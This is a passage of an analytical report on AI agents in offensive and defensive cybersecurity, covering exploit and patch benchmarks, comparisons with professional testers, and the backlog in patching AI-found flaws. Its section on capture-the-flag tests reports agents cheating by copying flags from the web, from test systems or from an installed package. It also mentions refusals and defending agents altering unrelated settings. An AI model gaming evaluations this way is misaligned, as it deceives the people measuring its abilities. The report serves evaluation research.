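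In the first job, the agent must find a flaw without a hint and write an exploit for it. The exploit must work on the current version of the system and fail on at least one version in which a known flaw has been patched. In the second, the agent must exploit a particular flaw whose details it is given. In the third, it is given the details and must patch the flaw. A prepared exploit must then fail, and the system must still pass checks on its health and functions.

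One of the systems, Lunary, is a platform for AI developers. It let a user delete someone else's project because the code never checked whether the user had permission. An agent completed the first job by noticing this and deleting another test user's project. The repair added one condition to the deletion command, limiting it to projects in the user's own organisation. The program doesn't crash, so CyberGym's method would miss a flaw like this.

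The agents had up to three attempts at each task. The results for four of the eight agents show how much performance depends on the software around the model.

| Agent | Model | Found | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | OpenAI o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Zhang, Ji and colleagues' own agent | OpenAI o3-high | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
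| Zhang, Ji and colleagues' own agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

In OpenAI's Codex CLI, o3 scored 42.5 percentage points higher on patching than on exploiting. In the researchers' own agent, it scored slightly lower on patching than on exploiting. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools did well at patching because their makers designed them for reading and editing code. Much of the defenders' lead therefore came from the tools, and a good tool for attackers might have reduced it.

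The defender's lead also depends on someone having already found the flaw. When the flaw is unknown, an attacker using the best agent would succeed 12.5% of the time, because the task of finding a flaw includes producing a working exploit. A defender would have to find the flaw and then patch it. If the flaws the agent found were no easier to patch than the rest, the defender would succeed about 11% of the time (12.5% × 90%), nearly as often as the attacker.

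The 90% score may also overstate how good the patches are, because the tests could miss a bad one, as Zhang, Ji and colleagues acknowledge. In the study of DARPA's contest, reviewers rejected at least 38% of the two basic agents' patches that had passed testing. A 38% rejection rate here would lower the 90% to about 56%, still above the 47.5% for exploits. This is only an illustration, because the flaws and agents differed between the two studies.

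A success rate gives a flaw with a $10 bounty the same weight as one with a $30,485 bounty, so an agent can score well while leaving the most valuable flaws unpatched. Bounty values add some information about which successes matter. Two agents each patched half of the flaws, for about $4,400 in bounties, while another patched 60%, for $11,285. The highest total for any agent was $14,422, less than half of the largest single bounty. Zhang, Ji and colleagues also report that agents completed $69,508 worth of patches, but this sum counts a flaw once for each agent that patched it.

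When the researchers told the agents what type of weakness to look for, the total value of the flaws found across all eight agents also rose, from $9,700 to $18,705. The standard catalogue lists fewer than 1,000 types, so an attacker or defender with enough computing power could try each one.

### When the service has to stay up

In BountyBench, nobody attacks the system while the agent repairs it. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran attacking and defending agents at the same time on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for security contests. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own while attacking the other team's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4, for a total of 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense.

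| Result | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It also kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| It also had no intrusion during the match | 7 | 15.2% |

On the simplest measure, the defenders were well ahead, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two rates were equal. But when Balassone and colleagues required the service to stay up, the defenders no longer led. More than half of the teams that patched a flaw also lost some availability, and defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

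Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter results as near-parity, but 46 attempts are too few to establish that. They estimate that the gap between the break-in rate and the 23.9% is somewhere between about 14 points in the defenders' favour and 22 points in the attackers'. The uncertainty may be larger still, because the two teams in a match faced the same type of machine and their results were probably related.

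The rules helped each side in some ways. Defenders started with full control of their own machine, while attackers received only a network address. A full takeover takes several steps, so the 15-minute limit probably hurt attackers more, and only one team managed one. But defenders had to repair a machine they had never seen while someone was attacking it, whereas most companies can test a patch before they install it.

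Twelve of the matches were draws, and captured flags decided only three of the other 11. The team that kept its services running better won the remaining eight. This is probably the study's most useful result for a company considering automatic repair, because the defending agents' own changes damaged the services.

People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the results don't measure how well the agents work entirely on their own. Two of the seven researchers, Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches, also worked for Alias Robotics, which makes the software they tested. The study urges defenders to adopt such software.

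A related test from the same month, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), runs 20-minute matches between different models on ten machines. The matches help show which model wins, but not whether attack is harder than defence.

All these figures describe models from 2025, and there seems to be no published study that repeats either comparison with models from late 2026. CWE-bench has recent scores only for finding and repairing flaws together, and ExploitGym and FrontierCyber have them only for attack. Claude Opus 5.5's 67.1% on CWE-bench and GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% on ExploitGym don't show that defenders are ahead, because the tests use different flaws and rules and give the agents different information.

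### Agents against professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared how well ten professionals and several agents found flaws in a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals received $2,000 each and agreed to work for at least ten hours. Lin and colleagues built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to helper agents and a separate part checks each finding before submission. They counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work.

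Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and its severity, with more for a flaw that the participant had actually exploited.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
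| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Ranked only by number of valid findings, it would have come third, because another professional found 13 simpler flaws. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. The agents submitted more false reports than people did, and checking reports takes staff time that is not included in the hourly rate. The agents also had trouble with programs that have graphical interfaces.

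Three of the agents in the table ran on GPT-5 and scored between 19.4 and 53.2. On Cybench, the capture-the-flag test, the same model solved 48.6% of the puzzles in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A buyer who relied on Cybench would therefore have thought the two agents about equal, although one scored nearly three times as much as the other on a real network. Planning, keeping notes and dividing up work matter much more across 8,000 machines than in a short puzzle.

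The comparison is with individual professionals, and a team would have done far better than any one of them. The ten together found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed. The university's staff also knew about the test and watched for trouble, and nobody earned points for going unnoticed. The results are good evidence that agents can do a tester's job, but weaker evidence about a real intruder, who has to avoid being caught.

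### Flags without the attack

A capture-the-flag score counts the secret strings an agent submits, but an agent can get one without carrying out the attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four tests. They traced where each flag first appeared and checked whether the agent had done anything by then that amounted to an exploit. Depending on the test, agents had demonstrated an exploit for only 62% to 87% of the flags.

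When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for those, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. The ranking of the models stayed much the same on Cybench, but on the set of Hack The Box challenges the new ranking had almost no relation to the old one. Rankings may therefore be less reliable than the rough level of the scores.

Some of the remaining flags were obtained without cheating. In 127 cases, the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning. Human reviewers found that the model had worked out 115 of these and recalled nine from training. Working out a flag without running an attack may take skill, for example in a cryptography puzzle, but it isn't evidence that the agent could break into a system.

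Looking up the answer is a more serious problem. *CTFusion* (2026) describes an agent whose success rate on a set of old puzzles rose from 12.59% to 24.07% when it could search the web. In 63 of the 71 cheating attempts in the logs, the agent copied the flag from an outside source. In one case it installed a software package that contained the flags for the entire test. Milner and colleagues also cite a *CTFusion* result in which agents solved 14.4% of the old puzzles but only 6.3% of the challenges in live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, but nobody had published their solutions yet.

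In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured how much cheating depends on instructions. They gave 22 models web access and the same 23 Cybench puzzles under three sets of instructions. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of the Cybench records they examined.

| Instruction | Clean passes | Passes with signs of cheating | Tasks with an attempt to cheat |
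|---|---|---|---|
| None about cheating | 132 | 78 | 33.0% |
| Solve the puzzle legitimately | 174 | 30 | 18.6% |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 174 | 11 | 8.5% |

When nobody told the models not to search for solutions, 37.1% of the passes showed signs of cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles but only two of them cleanly, so Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated its score fivefold. For someone reading the score, whether a model solved the puzzle itself matters more than whether it broke a rule, though "cheating" is a little harsh when the models were given no rule.

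The fivefold figure also exaggerates the error. When told to solve the puzzles legitimately, GPT-5.4 passed nine cleanly, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean passes to 20, one more than its original total of 19. These models could solve many of the puzzles whose answers they had looked up. Across all 22 models, the raw pass rate without instructions was 41.5%, while the clean pass rate was 26.1% without instructions and 34.4% under the strictest instruction. The 7.1-point gap between the raw rate and the clean rate under the strictest instruction is probably a better estimate of how far the raw score overstated the models' ability than the 15.4-point gap without instructions.

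Even under the strictest instruction, eight models had passes that showed signs of cheating, and some of the cheating moved from searching the web to looking for the answer in the test system. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore recommend cutting off the internet, isolating the test system and using unpublished puzzles, with instructions as an easy first step. The problem extends beyond security. *CheatBench* (2026) found that current agents often cheat across ten categories of work, and that how much they cheat depends on the task's wording, the available tools and the software that runs the agent.

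Reviewers can't catch every memorized solution by reading the logs. The Cybench puzzles in this study came from contests held between 2022 and 2024, and a model that learned a published solution in training could carry it out step by step, leaving a log that looks like a genuine attack. New challenges are the best protection against this, which is presumably why OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench from recent flaws.

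### Limits that make a score too low

Cheating and memorized answers raise scores, while refusals and limits on time or money lower them. In the ARTEMIS study, Claude Code recorded no findings because it refused the task. ARTEMIS used some of the same models and had no refusals, so the zero measured whether Claude Code would do the task in that setup. In BountyBench, o3 refused 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI but hardly ever in the researchers' own agent.

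Developers' filters can have an even larger effect. GPT-5.5 produced 120 exploits on ExploitGym with safeguards off, but OpenAI's default filters blocked every attempt when they were on. The first result shows the model's ability, while the second shows what an ordinary customer could get from it.

Some agents also stop early. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws and the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Opus 4.7 averaged only 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, although both had two hours. Opus 4.7 may have given up too soon or declined some of the work, and either would make seven a poor estimate of what it could do.

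Budgets matter for similar reasons. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt once it had cost $3 and counted it as a failure. In the ExploitGym paper, an average successful run by GPT-5.5 cost about $23, so a $3 cap would have turned many of those successes into failures. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 models scored higher on ExploitGym when they reasoned for longer, and that Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much output. Two models with equal scores can therefore differ a good deal in how much an attack would cost.

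### From a score to a real attack

A score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if someone has checked that the passes are genuine, because some may be copied answers. A developer that wants others to rely on its result should publish the pass rate before and after removing passes that weren't genuine, and state the time limit, the number of attempts, the tools and how it counted refusals.

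A test score can be a lower bound on a model's ability without predicting how often real attacks would succeed. In OpenAI's setup, GPT-6 Cyber could exploit 48.5% of a set of known flaws. A real attacker would also have to reach a machine with such a flaw and avoid being noticed. On Irregular's evasion tasks, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, though Astra did much better than Sol on other tasks. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

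The number of unpatched flaws can matter more than the model's score. Suppose an attacker can reach a company's systems and tries to exploit each known flaw, with the same success rates as on ExploitGym and with independent attempts. If the company has one such flaw, replacing GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-6 Cyber raises the attacker's chance of success from 32% to 48%. If it has ten, the chance rises from about 98% to over 99%. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, and working defences would lower these figures, but a company with ten open flaws gains far more from patching nine of them than from facing the weaker model.

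## Getting fixes to users before attackers strike

A patch doesn't protect a machine until it is running there. AI agents now find flaws faster than people can check, report and fix them and install the fixes, so most of the delay comes after discovery.

### From a report to an installed fix

When an agent finds a flaw in an open-source library, the people running the agent first have to triage the finding by confirming that it is real, judging how serious it is and discarding duplicates. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. In earlier work with Claude, Anthropic's researchers checked each finding and wrote the patches by hand, but the company brought in outside researchers as the volume grew.

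Companies that search their own code also lose time sorting and assigning the findings. According to OpenAI's *The Defense Factory*, 37% of the findings in the company's internal operation were duplicates. OpenAI also had to work out which team owned each faulty service. People did this at first, then agents assigned findings in batches, and teams eventually accepted 90.6% of the assignments.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder then tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline, usually 90 days. If a patch comes sooner, the finder normally waits about 45 days after it to publish, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic's policy shortens the target to seven days if someone is already exploiting the flaw. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator and to publish when the deadline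 expires.

A disclosure deadline gives maintainers a reason to fix a flaw, and it eventually warns users who would otherwise not know about it. But maintainers may not have time to meet the deadline. Anthropic says the serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked the company to slow down its reports. At two weeks each, a volunteer who received ten reports at once and fixed the flaws one at a time would need 20 weeks, well past the 90-day deadline.

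After maintainers accept a patch, they still have to release it, and other projects that include their code may have to release it too. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (November 2026) reported a critical flaw that OpenAI's models had helped find in Brotli, a compression library. Brotli is included in Node.js, which runs many web services, and in other products, so a fix helps their users only when each product ships it.

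Linux has a similar extra step, because most people get the kernel, the core of the operating system, from a distributor that tests and packages it. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) described a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Ubuntu and Red Hat both lacked fixes for it in October. Anthropic said it had used the flaw to take full control of servers with a particular networking feature turned on. Administrators who rely on a distributor usually have to wait for its fix, and can only turn off the feature in the meantime.

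The last step is installing the fix. A browser can update itself overnight, while a hospital or bank may test an update for weeks before it risks restarting a server.

### Project Glasswing in numbers

Anthropic published the first detailed results of Project Glasswing on 22 May 2026. By then, the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

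| Open-source scan, May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected, at any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Real, out of the 1,752 | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical, out of the 1,752 | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical and disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched, out of the 530 | 75 |

Each figure in the table down to the 1,094 confirmed flaws is part of an earlier one, but the 530 disclosed flaws are not a subset of the 1,094. They include 175 that Anthropic reported directly, whose severity only the model had judged. Anthropic also had another 827 serious flaws waiting to be disclosed, which brings the total to 1,357, more than the 1,094 confirmed. Dividing 530 by 1,094 therefore does not give a disclosure rate.

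The patch rate also depends on which flaws are counted. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had told them about. The 75 patches cover 0.3% of the suspected flaws, most of which maintainers had never heard of.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the totals for all severities on the same date. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97. Of the patched flaws, 75 were serious, so maintainers had patched 22 of the 1,066 less serious ones, or about 2%. They seem to have been dealing with the serious flaws first, although the severity labels came partly from the model and many of the reports of lesser flaws were unchecked.

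Anthropic (2026) has updated the dashboard since.

| Anthropic's dashboard | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects told of a flaw | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of disclosed | 6.1% | 12.4% |

Over 23 weeks, the share of disclosed flaws with a known patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic disclosed about 150 flaws a week in that period, and maintainers patched about 23 a week. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports, so most of the delay comes after they reply.

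Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94.2% of them as real. The rate may differ among the reports maintainers receive, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of those 5,087 reports directly, without outside review. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings, which reach them sooner, but they have to do the triage themselves.

### Disagreement over the numbers

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that there was something "fishy" about the data, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also rejected the common view that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

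Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were still early in the 90-day window. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to use Claude to look for those patches and probably misses some. Anthropic's reports were also adding to the load on maintainers who already had too many reports to handle.

Counting patches before the 90-day window closed can't explain most of the shortfall. All 1,596 flaws disclosed by 22 May had passed 90 days by late August, but the dashboard recorded only 629 patches by November. Even if all of those patches were for these flaws, they would cover only 39% of them. Some of the remaining flaws may be false alarms, since 1,129 of the 1,596 were unchecked, and some may have patches that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

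The best evidence that maintainers are overloaded comes from Linux. In September 2026, TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* described a graph from Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel maintainer, that shows a steep rise in recorded flaws. The kernel is approaching 2,000 of them per release, and its maintainers call themselves "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. They receive reports from Anthropic and other organisations.

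Schneier's suspicion about the data has some support too. Anthropic publishes a ledger next to its dashboard, with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the two in September for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202. The ledger contained 2,736 of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed at the time, and 245 of its entries had been withdrawn. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it enough. The ledger may also have been out of date, because Anthropic had updated it in bulk only twice.

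Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. The firms that checked findings in May confirmed a high rating for only 62.4% of the flaws that the model had rated high. Maintainers with too many reports use the ratings to decide what to fix first, and may stop trusting them if they are inflated. The inflation also means some of the unpatched flaws are less urgent than Anthropic's labels suggest. Garrity recalls that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

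Anthropic can hardly publish all the details Schneier demands, because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a compromise, it puts a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger. When it later reveals the finding, anyone can check the details against the fingerprint, so Anthropic cannot quietly change them. Until then, outsiders have to trust its totals. Anthropic could make its dashboard and ledger agree without violating coordinated disclosure.

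### Owners who fix their own code

Patching goes much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for the open-source flaws on the dashboard. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure.

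Anthropic didn't say how many customers were involved or how serious the flaws were, so the 30-to-one ratio doesn't measure how much faster any one team works. Companies may also have picked the easiest findings.

Firefox is a better example, because its code is open but Mozilla employs people to maintain it and can send updates straight to users. In March 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release, Firefox 150. The rise from 22 to 271 is evidence against Schneier's view of the model, at least compared with its predecessor, though Mozilla may also have searched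 harder the second time.

Mozilla said, in a statement LWN quotes in *Firefox*, that its team had so far found no category or complexity of flaw that humans can find and the model can't. That is a strong endorsement from people who had to read the findings, but it is about finding flaws. Mozilla's engineers still had to fix 271 of them and ship the fixes in a release.

Other large vendors have sped up. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before.

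Volunteers can also fix flaws quickly if the reports are good and few enough. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, where experts check findings first, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, fixed a cluster of reported flaws almost immediately, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The firm also improved how python.org checks and publishes its releases, which should help with both current and later fixes. The aiohttp example suggests that part of the delay comes from how finders report flaws, though one helpful team doesn't show that all 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard could respond as quickly.

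### OpenAI's results in Linux and Firefox

OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel shows how far finding vulnerabilities can outpace fixing them and getting the fixes to users. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 with the same research tools. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the run cost roughly $1,280 per vulnerability.

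OpenAI's pipeline also generated a proposed patch for each of the 948. By early November, however, OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers only 304 critical findings with suggested fixes, according to InternetUA.

OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws, but its headline figures don't include the number of patches they have accepted, so neither 948 nor 304 is a count of repairs. OpenAI titled its write-up *A thousand fewer paths to root*, where root is the account with full control of a Linux machine. The title will be accurate once maintainers have accepted fixes for all of these flaws and users have installed them.

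Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed, so attackers could learn that these existed without a model like OpenAI's. All 948 flaws require an attacker to already have some access to the machine. They are therefore less dangerous than a flaw that anyone on the internet can use, but still very useful to an intruder who has broken in as an ordinary user.

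GPT-6 Cyber helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. It also helped OpenAI show that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought. OpenAI gave Mozilla's engineers proofs, repeatable tests and suggested fixes, which should save them much of the triage. Mozilla had begun distributing updates by 7 November, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

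These 81 flaws turned up months after Mozilla had fixed the 271 that Mythos Preview found. Some may be in newer code, but the earlier search probably missed many of them, so a vendor that has scanned its software with one model should expect the next model to find more.

### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between when a fix is released and when users install it. It is dangerous because a published fix reveals the flaw while some users are still running the old version. For example, if a patch makes a program check the length of a message, anyone who compares the two versions can see that the old one didn't check.

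In open-source projects, the exposure can begin before the release, because the public can often read a change as soon as maintainers merge it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as "patched upstream" when a patch has landed, but notes that this does not guarantee wide installation. Some of the 629 flaws counted as patched may therefore be at their most dangerous now, because the fix is public and many users still don't have it.

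Attackers have long studied patches, but the work took skill and time, which gave users a few days or weeks to update. In November 2026 Google reported finding an AI system that turned patches into attacks without human input. If such systems spread, attackers will be able to try every patch instead of choosing which ones are worth an expert's attention.

A company's safety then depends on whether it installs an update before attackers can turn the patch into an attack. Suppose it installs updates seven days after their release. If attackers need ten days, the company is protected three days before they are ready. If they need one day, it is exposed for six days, even though its staff install updates as quickly as before.

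This also weakens one part of coordinated disclosure. Finders hold back their reports for about 45 days after a patch so that users can update. The delay helps only to the extent that the report reveals more than the patch, and a system that can work from the patch alone doesn't need the report.

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that the PHP project shipped fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes reached users. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

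According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), attacks had succeeded by 26 October against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. This was much better than many had feared, though it isn't clear how much fast updates, restricted access to sites and slower-than-expected attackers each contributed. The decoys show that unpatched servers were in real danger within five days, so the result offers little reassurance to a website owner who updates once a month.

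Anthropic advises software developers to release security fixes sooner and make updates easy to install, and advises companies to spend less time testing them. Shorter testing is riskier because some patches break things or leave the flaw open, so Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, multi-factor sign-in and thorough logs. The sites that limited access during the PHP emergency gained time in a similar way.

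### Who gains more, defenders or attackers

OpenAI argues that defenders have two structural advantages: they can give agents direct access to their own code, and they can use the strongest models while attackers have to rely on open-weight ones. Anthropic says developers will also be able to catch flaws before releasing software, and expects this to make code far more secure in the long run.

The argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one usable flaw, and that users update slowly, so attackers can keep exploiting a flaw for some time after it is fixed. All five premises are partly true, and which side has the advantage depends on how far each one holds for a particular kind of software.

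Access to the source code gives defenders an advantage in software that their company wrote itself and never published, but not in the open-source components inside it. Companies that write their own software can also patch it fastest. But attackers can exploit flaws without seeing the code. In one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 40.3% of the flaws in web applications whose source it couldn't see.

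**Defenders get stronger models earlier.** Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Coordinated disclosure normally takes about four and a half months, with 90 days for a fix and 45 more for installation. In principle, then, defenders have time to find a flaw with a new model, fix it and install the fix before an equally capable model is free to download.

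Much of the open-source world hasn't kept to that schedule. If Epoch AI's estimate applied to Mythos Preview, which dates from 7 April, an equally capable open-weight model would have arrived between early October and early November. By 2 November, when the head start would have been nearly over, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, and thousands more suspected flaws were still waiting for triage. An attacker with such a model might not find the same flaws or be able to exploit them.

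The lead may also be shorter than six months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind on general benchmarks. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available for download on 4 November, after Epoch AI made its estimate. Moonshot removed attack material from its training data, so the model may be further behind in security than in general ability, but the next developer might not do the same.

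Attackers also don't have to wait for open weights if they can steal access to a restricted model or have a capable one of their own. The Hacker News notes that attackers are increasingly abusing open-weight models with their safeguards removed. OpenAI illustrates the defender's window with a chart of rising capabilities, but it labels the curves as explanatory, not as measurements or forecasts, so the chart isn't evidence of how long the window will last.

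**Defenders can fix flaws before release.** This may prove to be their most lasting advantage, because attackers can't scan a version that only the company has, and a flaw that never ships has no patch gap. But it doesn't protect software that people already run, which contained nearly all the flaws in this section. How well it works also depends on the model that scans the code. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 Linux exploits and its successor produced 948, so the newer model might find flaws in code that the older one passed.

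**Attackers need only one flaw.** The cost of OpenAI's Linux run gives a rough idea of how much money this saves them. Finding and exploiting all 948 flaws cost $1.2 million, but an attacker who wanted only one could stop after spending a small fraction of that. An attack could still cost more than Kovacs's average of $1,280 per flaw, since the attacker might search for a long time before the first success and would also need a way into the machine. Most serious break-ins also require several flaws or a stolen password, and each gives the defender another chance to stop the attack.

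A flaw's value to an attacker also depends on how likely defenders are to find it too. Different searchers do sometimes find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 revealed findings in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In a June review, VulnCheck pointed to a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that a company called AISLE had supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. If AI systems tend to find the same flaws, each patch removes one that an attacker would probably have found. Leaving a known flaw unpatched also becomes more dangerous, because an attacker may already have found it. It is unclear from the ledger how often different searchers find the same flaws, since Anthropic has revealed only a small part of what it found.

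**Users update slowly.** This premise is weakest for browsers and strongest for servers and products with old components. Mozilla can put 271 fixes into one release and deliver it automatically. A company that runs Linux may have to wait for a maintainer, a distributor and its own testing team. These delays add up, and a model that is better at finding vulnerabilities doesn't shorten them.

Agents can shorten some of that wait, for example by testing an update against a copy of the company's systems. But the figures from Glasswing and from OpenAI's Linux run count only flaws found, reported or patched. They don't count the machines that still run the old version, and so remain vulnerable, a week after a fix comes out.
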